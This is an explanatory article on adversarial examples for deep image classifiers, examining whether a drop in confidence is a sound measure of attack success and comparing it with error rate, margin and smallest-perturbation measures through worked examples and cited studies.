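# Confidence reduction as a measure of attack success on deep image classifiers

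## What do confidence, calibration and attack success mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, along with its confidence, a number that expresses how likely the label is to be right. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a good classifier fail. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples, and researchers have studied them extensively since 2013. They mostly count an attack as a success when the label comes out wrong. But an attack can also lower the confidence without changing the label, and some taxonomies list this as a separate goal. Whether confidence reduction is a sensible measure of success depends on what the confidence number means, which depends in part on how the network computes it.

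### From pixels to a label

A deep network passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

The results are all positive and add up to one. The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability, and that class is the predicted label.

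Suppose a network knows three classes, and a photograph of a cat produces logits of 3.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and 0.5 for fox. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1.6, which sum to 29.1, so the network assigns "cat" a probability of 20.1/29.1, or 0.69. An attacker now alters the image a little, and then alters it some more (the numbers are invented):

| Image | Logits: cat, dog, fox | Probabilities: cat, dog, fox | Predicted label | True-label confidence | Top-label confidence | Margin |
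|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 0.69, 0.25, 0.06 | cat | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| Mild attack | 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 | 0.49, 0.40, 0.11 | cat | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Stronger attack | 1.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | dog | 0.24 | 0.67 | −1.0 |

True-label confidence is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and top-label confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. The two are equal as long as the prediction is correct, but they differ once the label flips. In this example, true-label confidence fell to 0.24 under the stronger attack, while top-label confidence was 0.67, almost its original value. Someone who looked only at top-label confidence would conclude that the stronger attack had less effect than the mild one. However, a system in use can report only top-label confidence, because true-label confidence requires knowing the correct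 class.

An attack's confidence drop is the classifier's confidence on the clean image minus its confidence on the attacked image, averaged over images. Unless stated otherwise, this is confidence in the true label. The margin in the last column is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it is negative when the classifier predicts the wrong label.

The usual test model in this literature is a residual network, which is built from blocks that each add their output to their input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design. A block can pass its input along nearly unchanged when little change is needed, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, became a standard reference. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) called the family the "gold-standard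 architecture" of numerous publications, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still generates its adversarial images on a ResNet-50 by default.

### When a confidence of 0.8 means 80%

Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but nothing in the formula guarantees that a network which reports 0.69 is right 69% of the time. Calibration is the name for that agreement. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: for every confidence level $p$,

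$$\Pr(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{top-label confidence} = p) = p$$

If a network is perfectly calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration describes groups of predictions, so it cannot be checked on a single image. It also differs from accuracy, since a network that reported a confidence of 0.5 on every image and got half of them right would be perfectly calibrated but of little use.

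A finite test set rarely contains many predictions at exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into $M$ bins of equal width and compare averages. Write $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ for the accuracy within bin $m$, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ for the average top-label confidence in it, $|B_m|$ for the number of predictions it holds and $n$ for the total. The expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

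Here is a small case with 100 predictions, all of which happen to fall into three bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.08. Average confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.73, so the network is overconfident. It would be underconfident if average confidence were below accuracy. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in a 110-layer residual network. The ECE equals the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy only because confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin. If 12 of the 20 predictions in the lowest bin had been correct, accuracy in that bin would exceed confidence by 0.05 instead of falling 0.05 below it. The ECE would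 stay at 0.08, but the overall gap would shrink to 0.06.

The simplest repair is to divide every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+\dots+e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them less equal. For the clean cat photograph, $T=2$ lowers the confidence from 0.69 to 0.53, and $T=0.5$ raises it to 0.88. As $T$ grows without limit, every class's probability approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches zero, the predicted class's probability approaches 1. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and choose the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on a separate set of labelled images.

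### What the attacker may do

An adversarial perturbation is the change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an image $x$. Without a limit on this change, the attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, and the classifier would be correct to answer "dog". The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ sets the limit by requiring $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ in a stated norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker may not change any single pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, which permits a large change to a few pixels. Wang and colleagues follow common practice with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, or 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. Such budgets match real threats poorly, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but they are precise enough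 to test a claim against.

Within the budget, the attacker usually searches for the perturbation that most increases the network's loss, the penalty that training minimizes. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the true-label confidence, so raising the loss means lowering that confidence. An attack of this type therefore works by reducing confidence throughout, even when its author plans to judge its success only by the predicted label.

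Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge or none. Many black-box attackers can still send images to the system and read back labels or confidences. Others build the adversarial image on their own network and hope that it transfers to the victim. When Wang and colleagues ran a ten-step attack on a ResNet-50 with full access, it succeeded on 99.6% of images, but the same adversarial images fooled a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, only 7.5% of the time.

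### Counting wrong labels

Two rates summarise how often an attack produces a wrong label, and they have different denominators. Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack flips 600 of those 800. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct images that the attack causes the network to misclassify, here 600/800 or 75%. The error rate under attack is the share of all test images with a wrong label afterwards. It includes the 200 that were wrong from the start and comes to 80%. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, state the link between them in terms of accuracy, from which it follows that

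$$\text{error rate under attack} = 1 - \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Attack success rate excludes the network's ordinary mistakes. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, uses it for that reason. This matters even when two networks share an architecture, because their accuracy also depends on training. Wightman and colleagues list training recipes that give ResNet-50 anywhere from 75.3% to 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An attack with a 50% success rate against networks at both ends of that range would leave error rates of about 62% and 60%, a difference due entirely to their accuracy before the attack.

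According to *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, the literature has used the names fooling rate, attack success rate and error rate for the same ratio. Wang and colleagues divide by all adversarial images, so an image that the victim network already misclassified before the attack can count as a success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem in most of its experiments by testing on 500 images that every system involved classified correctly before the attack. The two rates are equal on such a set.

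A low rate of either kind can mean a robust network or a weak attack. Ideally, we would know the network's robust accuracy, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines as the share of test images for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. Running attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find perturbations that the others missed. This bound can be loose. Wang and colleagues found that a single-step attack succeeded on 49.2% of images, about half the rate of the ten-step version on the same ResNet-50 at the same budget.

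### Four goals for an attacker

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, set out what an attacker might want from a classifier. They arrange four goals in order of increasing complexity:

1. **Confidence reduction:** lower the confidence of the output.
2. **Misclassification:** change the label to any class other than the original one.
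3. **Targeted misclassification:** produce an input that the network assigns to a chosen class. The input need not start out as anything; a pattern of speckles that the network labels as a digit would do.
4. **Source/target misclassification:** take a specific input, such as an existing image of one digit, and make the network assign it to a chosen other class.

In the cat example, the mild attack achieves confidence reduction and the stronger one achieves misclassification. If the attacker was aiming for "dog", the stronger attack also achieves source/target misclassification.

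For every goal except confidence reduction, the label determines whether the attack succeeded. Papernot and colleagues define confidence reduction as "reduce the output confidence classification (thereby introducing class ambiguity)" and give no threshold. A fall from 0.69 to 0.68 would satisfy the first part of this definition. The part in brackets seems to require more, but a larger drop does not always create more ambiguity. The mild attack lowers the confidence for cat by 0.20, from 0.69 to 0.49, with dog at 0.40, which leaves the class ambiguous. A fall from 0.99 to 0.75 is larger but leaves little doubt about the class. Their experiments do not provide a threshold either, because the 97.10% success rate they report, for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, is the share of inputs that ended up in the attacker's chosen class.

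Later papers define confidence reduction in different ways. In *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), the label may change or not, and "a reduction of confidence is enough to meet the goal". *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, requires the label to stay the same, a condition that Papernot and colleagues did not state. Under that condition, the stronger attack on the cat would not count as confidence reduction, although it lowered true-label confidence far more than the mild one did. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) keeps the original four goals and their order, with confidence reduction as the least complex, which can be read as making it a stage on the way to another goal.

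Much of the field has not treated confidence reduction as an attack goal. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists it but remarks that the literature on adversarial examples had not explored it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) names two key goals, targeted and untargeted misclassification. NIST describes adversarial examples in evasion attacks, which alter the input of a finished model, as inputs that the model misclassifies. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three competing definitions of an adversarial example. The first requires the new prediction to differ from the prediction on the clean image, the second from the true label of the altered image, and the third from the true label of the original. A perturbation that lowers the model's confidence in "cat" from 0.69 to 0.49 meets none of these definitions.

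A system that acts only on the label behaves identically at confidences of 0.69 and 0.49, which is a reason not to count confidence reduction as success. But some systems also act on the confidence, and for them the mild attack may already have changed the outcome. So it remains open whether confidence reduction is a success in its own right or only progress towards misclassification.

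## When does a fall in confidence mean a wrong label?

How much we can infer about the label from a confidence value depends on the number of classes. Suppose a classifier with $K$ classes assigns the correct class a probability $p$, its true-label confidence. If $p$ is above 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2, so none of them can reach $p$ and the label is correct. If $p$ is below $1/K$, the other $K-1$ classes share more than $(K-1)/K$, an average of more than $1/K$ each, so at least one of them exceeds $p$ and the label is wrong.

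Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, state both thresholds and correctly note that there is no guarantee between them. A slightly stronger claim also holds, because the label can be either correct or wrong at every true-class probability $p$ strictly between $1/K$ and 1/2. If the other classes split the remaining $1-p$ equally, each gets $(1-p)/(K-1)$, which is less than $p$ whenever $p$ exceeds $1/K$, so the label is correct. If one other class gets all of $1-p$, its probability is greater than $p$ whenever $p$ is below 1/2, so the label is wrong.

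On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, this uncertain zone runs from 0.001 to 0.5. A true-label confidence of 0.30 falls well inside it (the numbers are invented):

| Case | True class | Strongest rival | Other 998 classes together | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | correct |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | wrong |

An attack that turned case A into case B would succeed without lowering true-label confidence. An attack could even succeed while raising true-label confidence, for example to 0.35 with the rival class at 0.40. Another attack could lower true-label confidence from 0.95 to 0.01 without changing the predicted label, if the other 999 classes shared the rest about equally, at roughly 0.001 each.

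The cat photograph has three possible classes, so a confidence in cat between 0.33 and 0.50 doesn't determine whether the label is correct. The mild attack reduced the confidence to 0.49, and the label stayed correct only because dog had no more than 0.40. The stronger attack reduced it to 0.24, which is below 1/3, so the label had to be wrong whatever the other two probabilities were.

With real networks, few images may fall in the zone. Corbière and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the true-label confidences of correct and incorrect predictions hardly overlapped. They suggest overconfidence as one possible explanation, which makes sense because a network that gives nearly all its probability to one class seldom leaves the true class with a middling value. But they measured this on ordinary test images. An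 attacker who stops short of the decision boundary, the border in image space where the label changes, can deliberately put images into the zone.

### What the margin adds

The sign of the margin $m$, the true class's lead over its strongest rival, gives the label directly. To see how the margin limits confidence, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_y}$, where $z_y$ is the true class's logit:

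$$p = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j - z_y}}$$

The strongest rival contributes exactly $e^{-m}$ to the sum. Each of the other $K-2$ classes contributes something between zero and $e^{-m}$. The sum therefore lies between $e^{-m}$ and $(K-1)e^{-m}$, and

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Confidence is at the lower bound when all the rivals tie, and it approaches the upper bound when only one rival matters. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) gives a more general pair of bounds, which start from separate limits on each logit difference. Setting $m=0$ in the version above returns $1/K$ and 1/2, the two thresholds from before. The table shows the range of true-label confidence at a few margins:

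| Margin | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.006 to 0.047 | 0.00005 to 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.95 | 0.02 to 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.992 to 0.999 | 0.52 to 0.999 |

With ten classes, a margin of 3 guarantees a confidence of at least 0.69. With 1,000 classes, the confidence at the same margin can be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.95. Only a margin above $\log 999$, about 6.9, then guarantees a confidence above 1/2.

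The same $\log(K-1)$ appears in a proof in *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). *MMA Training* defines a soft margin that counts every rival class. In the notation used here, the soft margin equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so it carries the same information as true-label confidence. The paper shows that the soft margin is never more than $\log(K-1)$ below the ordinary margin, and that its gradient in image space lies along the same line as the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. An attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient therefore raises the combined strength of all the rivals relative to the true class, while the label depends only on the strongest rival. With many classes, such an attack can lower confidence a good deal by strengthening dozens of weak rivals, none of which comes close to overtaking the true class.

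Corbière and colleagues also consider the ratio of true-label confidence to top-label confidence, which has no uncertain zone because it equals 1 for every correct prediction and is below 1 for every wrong one. The softmax denominators cancel, so the ratio for a wrong prediction is $e^m$. It measures how far the logits have moved past the boundary, but not any drop in confidence while the label is still correct.

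The margin at an image does not determine how much an attacker must change the image to flip its label, because the logits can change slowly or steeply around it. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin at a point while its output changes arbitrarily sharply nearby. The proof uses a two-class network with one logit fixed at zero and the other equal to $A$ at the image and falling at rate $n$ in one direction. With $A=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, the confidence is 0.99995, yet the label flips after a step of just over 0.01. Ding and colleagues use "margin" to mean the distance in image space to the point where the label flips, rather than the difference in logits, and robustness depends on that distance.

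### What an average reveals about the error rate

Papers that report confidence usually give an average over a test set. Let $c$ be the mean true-label confidence and $e$ the error rate on the same images. Every misclassified image has a true-label confidence of at most 1/2, so it falls short of full confidence by at least 1/2. The average shortfall is $1-c$, and the wrong images alone contribute at least $e/2$ to it, which gives $e \le 2(1-c)$. For the other direction, every correctly classified image has a true-label confidence of at least $1/K$. The correct images therefore contribute at least $(1-e)/K$ to the average, and $e \ge 1-Kc$. Since an error rate can't leave the range from 0 to 1,

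$$\max(0,\;1-Kc) \;\le\; e \;\le\; \min(1,\;2(1-c))$$

Suppose an attack leaves a mean true-label confidence of 0.6 on ImageNet. If the confidence is exactly 0.6 on every image, every label is correct. But the mean is also about 0.6 if the network assigns the true class a confidence of 1 on 20% of the images and, on the other 80%, assigns it slightly less than 0.5 and one other class slightly more. A mean of 0.6 is therefore compatible with error rates from zero to about 80%.

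| Mean true-label confidence | Error rate, 2 classes | Error rate, 10 classes | Error rate, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 20% |
| 0.6 | 0 to 80% | 0 to 80% | 0 to 80% |
| 0.3 | 40 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 0.05 | 90 to 100% | 50 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

With 1,000 classes, an average confidence in the correct class between 0.001 and 0.5 is consistent with any error rate from 0% to 100%. Many of the averages expected from a strong attack fall in this range.

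The upper bound is related to an older result about majority votes, in which many simple classifiers vote and the label with the most weight wins. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, prove for two classes that the vote's error rate is at most twice that of a single voter drawn at random. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, state the rule for any set of labels. The rule applies here if the softmax probabilities are treated as the weights of the votes. A classifier that drew its label at random from those probabilities would be wrong at an average rate of $1-c$, and the actual classifier, which returns the class with the most weight, is wrong at most twice as often.

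Both papers warn that the bound can be loose. Bastian and colleagues note that it carries no information once the random voter's error rate exceeds 1/2, which here corresponds to a mean confidence below 0.5. Germain and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the correct side barely wins every vote. The majority is then never wrong, but because the random voter is wrong almost half the time, the bound still allows the majority an error rate of nearly 100%.

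The error rate is at least the share of images with a true-label confidence below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and at most the share at or below 1/2. Reporting these two shares would be more useful than reporting the average. If few images fall between the thresholds, as Corbière and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, the two shares nearly determine the error rate.

### Two classes and a single pixel

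With two classes, $1/K$ is 1/2, so the thresholds coincide and there is no uncertain zone between them. The two margin bounds also coincide, giving $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The predicted label is therefore wrong whenever the true-label confidence is below 1/2 and correct whenever it is above 1/2.

*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020) describes such a case. The target was an IBM breast cancer detector that takes 64-by-64-pixel images cut from microscope slides of tumours and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of mitosis, or cell division. The attacker sees only this score and may change one pixel to any colour. An evolutionary search starts with 200 candidate changes and repeatedly recombines them, keeping those that move the score in the desired direction. To concentrate on clear cases, the team used only mitosis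 images that scored at least 0.9 before the attack.

When an image contains mitosis, the detector's score is the true-label confidence. Over 3,749 attacks, the mean score fell from 0.96 to 0.20, and 3,407 of the attacks (91%) pushed the score below 0.5, the threshold Korpihalkola and colleagues use for success. If the detector's cutoff is also 0.5, then 3,407 is the number of wrong labels. The mean alone would have been less informative, because with $c=0.20$ and $K=2$ the bounds only place the error rate between 60% and 100%.

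Korpihalkola and colleagues leave the 1,594 least successful attacks out of the 91%, although they regard them as failures. In these cases the search stopped straight after its initial candidates, and the score changed by only 0.06 on average. Counting them lowers the success rate to 64% (3,407 of 5,343 attempts).

They also tried the reverse, making normal images look like mitosis. The search stopped at once on 80,520 of 80,725 images, which left 205 attacks. They report that 173 of these (84%) raised the score above 0.5, but also that the mean score afterwards was 0.36 and the median 0.31. These figures can't all be right. A mean mitosis score of 0.36 is a mean true-label confidence of 0.64 for normal images, and the upper bound then limits the error rate to 72%. The median is stricter, since it means that at least half of the scores stayed below 0.5. The figures would be consistent if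 173 were the number of attacks that did *not* reach 0.5, but that is a guess.

### Why top-label confidence falls and then rises

As an attack grows stronger, top-label confidence, the only kind that a system in use can report, tends to go down and then up again. To see why, suppose that each unit of attack strength takes 1 from the cat photograph's logit for cat, adds 1 to the logit for dog and leaves fox alone:

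| Attack strength | Logits: cat, dog, fox | True-label confidence | Top-label confidence | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | cat |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | tie |
| 1 | 2.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | dog |
| 2 | 1.0, 4.0, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 | dog |
| 3 | 0.0, 5.0, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | dog |

Top-label confidence falls until the tie, while the label is cat, and rises after it, when the label is dog. The two classes have equal confidence at the tie, so top-label confidence is at most 1/2 there, however many classes there are. A different temperature would make the dip deeper or shallower but would not move the tie. The drop in top-label confidence is 0.22 at the tie. It is zero at strength 1, where the network is as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one before the attack, and negative at higher strengths.

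The straight-line movement of the logits in this example is less artificial than it looks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way. From this they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss $J$ at the clean image once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

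$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x,y)\bigr)$$

In a plot of all ten logits for one image of a handwritten 4, the logits followed piecewise straight lines as $\epsilon$ varied along this direction. The classifier kept the wrong label over a wide range of $\epsilon$, and its predictions became extreme when $\epsilon$ was large. As the gap between the leading logit and the rest steadily grows, softmax gives the leading class a probability close to 1.

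They tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, their $\epsilon$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range. They justify such a large budget by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white and that people can still read the altered images.

| Network | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error rate under attack | Mean confidence in the wrong label |
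|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network trained on adversarial examples | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is a deep network built from piecewise linear units. On the MNIST images that the ordinary maxout network got wrong, its average confidence was 97.6%, which left an average of at most 2.4% for the correct digit. True-label confidence was therefore close to zero, but top-label confidence was too high to indicate an error. Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network was still confident when it made mistakes.

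The RBF network reacts differently because its units respond only to images close to a stored pattern. Its confidence averaged 60.6% on clean images and 1.2% on the adversarial ones it got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues regard such low confidence as the proper response to an unfamiliar input. The 1.2% can't come from a softmax over ten classes, because the largest of ten probabilities that add up to one is at least 10%, so the thresholds of 1/2 and $1/K$ don't apply to this network. The network also generalizes poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks with the same resistance, they got high training error.

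These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks are small and over a decade old, and FGSM is a weak attack by later standards. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that FGSM produced an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps, so increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference. The paper's iterative attack towards the least likely class produced an error rate above 99%. The 17.9% for the adversarially trained network is therefore best read as a minimum.

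In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked trained versions of all 6,466 distinct network designs in NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark for automatic architecture search. For FGSM they used ten budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255 and an extreme one of 255/255, and they recorded mean confidences on CIFAR-10. For the one true class they plot, true-label confidence falls as the budget grows. Confidence in correct predictions also falls. Confidence in incorrect predictions first rises, as in the cat example, then drops again beyond a certain budget.

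Jung and colleagues report this second fall without explaining it. One plausible cause is that FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image, and a long step in that direction can end in a region where the gradient no longer favours the class that was winning. The averages also cover changing groups of images, so the curves don't track any single image. As the budget grows, images move from the correct group to the incorrect one, and those that have only just crossed the boundary add low confidences to the incorrect group's average. FGSM is also a mild attack. At a budget of 1/255, networks that a local search had selected for clean accuracy were still about 64% accurate under FGSM, but only 19% accurate under an adaptive attack with 100 steps.

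A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack never gets weaker as the budget grows. But a particular attack can get weaker. In experiments on machine learning for voting, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that one network's robustness rose from zero at a budget of 64/255 to 0.453 at 255/255.

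## How does confidence drop compare with error rate as a measure?

Confidence drop and error rate can rank two attacks in opposite order. Suppose a ten-class network labels ten test images correctly, each with a true-label confidence of 0.99, and two attacks have the same perturbation budget. Attack A lowers the confidence to 0.55 on every image, so all ten labels stay correct because 0.55 is above 1/2. Attack B lowers it to 0.05 on four images and leaves the other six unchanged. Those four labels are wrong because 0.05 is below $1/K = 0.1$. For the remaining measures, assume that one rival class gets practically all the probability that the true class doesn't have.

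| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Which looks stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate under attack | 0% | 40% | B |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 40% | B |
| Confidence drop | 0.44 | 0.376 | A |
| Drop in top-label confidence | 0.44 | 0.016 | A |
| Average margin after the attack | 0.2 | 1.6 | A |
| Average confidence in the wrong class, misclassified images only | none | 0.95 | B |

Each image that attack B flips adds 0.94 to its total drop, and each image that attack A leaves correct adds 0.44. Two images that are still classified correctly therefore count almost as much as one that is misclassified. To overtake attack A, attack B would have to flip a fifth image, which would raise its average drop to 0.47. Averaging the margin doesn't help either, because the large positive margins of the six images that B left alone outweigh the four negative ones.

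For a system that acts only on the label, B is the stronger attack at this budget. But with a slightly larger budget, A might flip all ten images while B still flips four. Alternatively, A's confidences might level off at 0.55, and A would never flip any. The drop of 0.44 is the same in both cases, so we would have to test at more than one budget to find out which is true.

### What each measure responds to

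Confidence drop changes with the temperature, which rescales confidence without altering any label and so leaves error rate unchanged. Unlike error rate, confidence drop also measures the progress of an attack that has not yet flipped the label.

| Measure | What it measures | Does temperature alter it? | Does it register partial progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate under attack | Share of all test images with a wrong label afterwards | No | No |
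| Attack success rate | Share of originally correct images that the attack flips | No | No |
| Confidence drop | Average loss of true-label confidence | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence in the wrong class | How sure the network is of its mistakes | Yes | No, it exists only after a flip |
| Margin | The true class's lead over its strongest rival | Its size, but not its sign | Yes |
| Smallest successful perturbation | How far an image must move before its label is wrong | No | Yes, as a distance |

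The last row refers to the true smallest perturbation. A gradient-based attack may find a larger one, and temperature can affect how well the attack searches.

### The best case for confidence drop

Confidence drop is most useful when hardly any labels change. Suppose two attacks on a well-defended network flip none of the labels on 1,000 images, so both have a success rate of zero. One lowers the average true-label confidence from 0.90 to 0.70, and the other only to 0.88. A researcher choosing which attack to develop further would reasonably start with the first, although the larger drop doesn't prove that it came closer to flipping any labels.

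*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports both confidence drop and attack success rate, though for networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic rather than for image classifiers. The shallowest network had a large median drop with a wide spread, and the deepest had a small drop with little spread. The study also compared FGSM, the single-step attack, with two iterative attacks that take many small steps, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the closely related basic iterative method (BIM). The iterative attacks generally caused slightly larger drops, as one would expect from stronger attacks. Box plots of the drops show the spread as well as the typical value, and would have immediately distinguished attack A from attack B.

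Recording confidence is also useful in small physical tests. An attacker who prints a sticker and photographs it might have only ten photographs, so the error rate can take only eleven values. If the sticker flips none of the ten, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Confidence gives a number for every photograph. If one sticker lowers it by an average of 0.20 and another by 0.05, and the difference between them varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error over ten scenes is about 0.03. The gap of 0.15 is then almost five standard errors, even though both stickers have an error rate of zero. This assumes that the scenes are independent, which ten shots of one object from similar angles would not be.

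Confidence adds useful information to error rate only if a paper specifies which confidence it measured and on which images. *Exploring Secure Machine Learning Through Payload Injection and FGSM Attacks on ResNet-50* (2025) tested 15 images. Accuracy was 53.33%, or eight correct images, both before and after the attack, but confidence rose. The paper attributes the rise to perturbations that cause misclassifications and inflate the network's confidence in them. But unchanged accuracy is no evidence of new misclassifications. If the figure is top-label confidence, the attack may have only raised the network's confidence in the seven labels that were already wrong. True-label confidence on the eight correctly classified images would have been a better test of whether the attack made any progress toward misclassification.

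### The smallest successful perturbation

Confidence is not the only graded measure. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the smallest successful perturbation has size

$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{the predicted label of } x+\delta \text{ is not } y\}$$

Let $r(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify image $x$, with $r(x)=0$ if the network already gets it wrong. With the best possible attack at budget $\epsilon$, the network misclassifies exactly the images with $r(x)\le\epsilon$, so the error rate is the share of these images. An error rate at one budget is a single point on the curve of error rate against budget.

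Suppose two networks make no errors under attack at a budget of 4/255, but the first network's labels all flip at 5/255 and the second's at 20/255. Their error rates at 4/255 are identical, but $r(x)$ shows that fooling the second network takes a perturbation four times as large. This is a strong objection to the case for confidence drop, because $r(x)$ also separates networks when errors are near zero, and its units don't depend on calibration.

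The drawback is that exact values of $r(x)$ are usually intractable to compute, as Carlini and colleagues point out. An attack can find a perturbation that works, but a smaller one may exist, so the size it finds is an upper bound on $r(x)$ and tends to make the network look more robust than it is. Some attacks look for small perturbations directly. For attacks that instead maximize the loss within a fixed budget, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on the budget for each image. Locating the smallest successful budget between 0 and 64 brightness steps to within one step takes six runs, so an attack with 100 iterations per run needs 600 per image. The search can also go wrong if the attack fails at one budget but would succeed at a smaller one.

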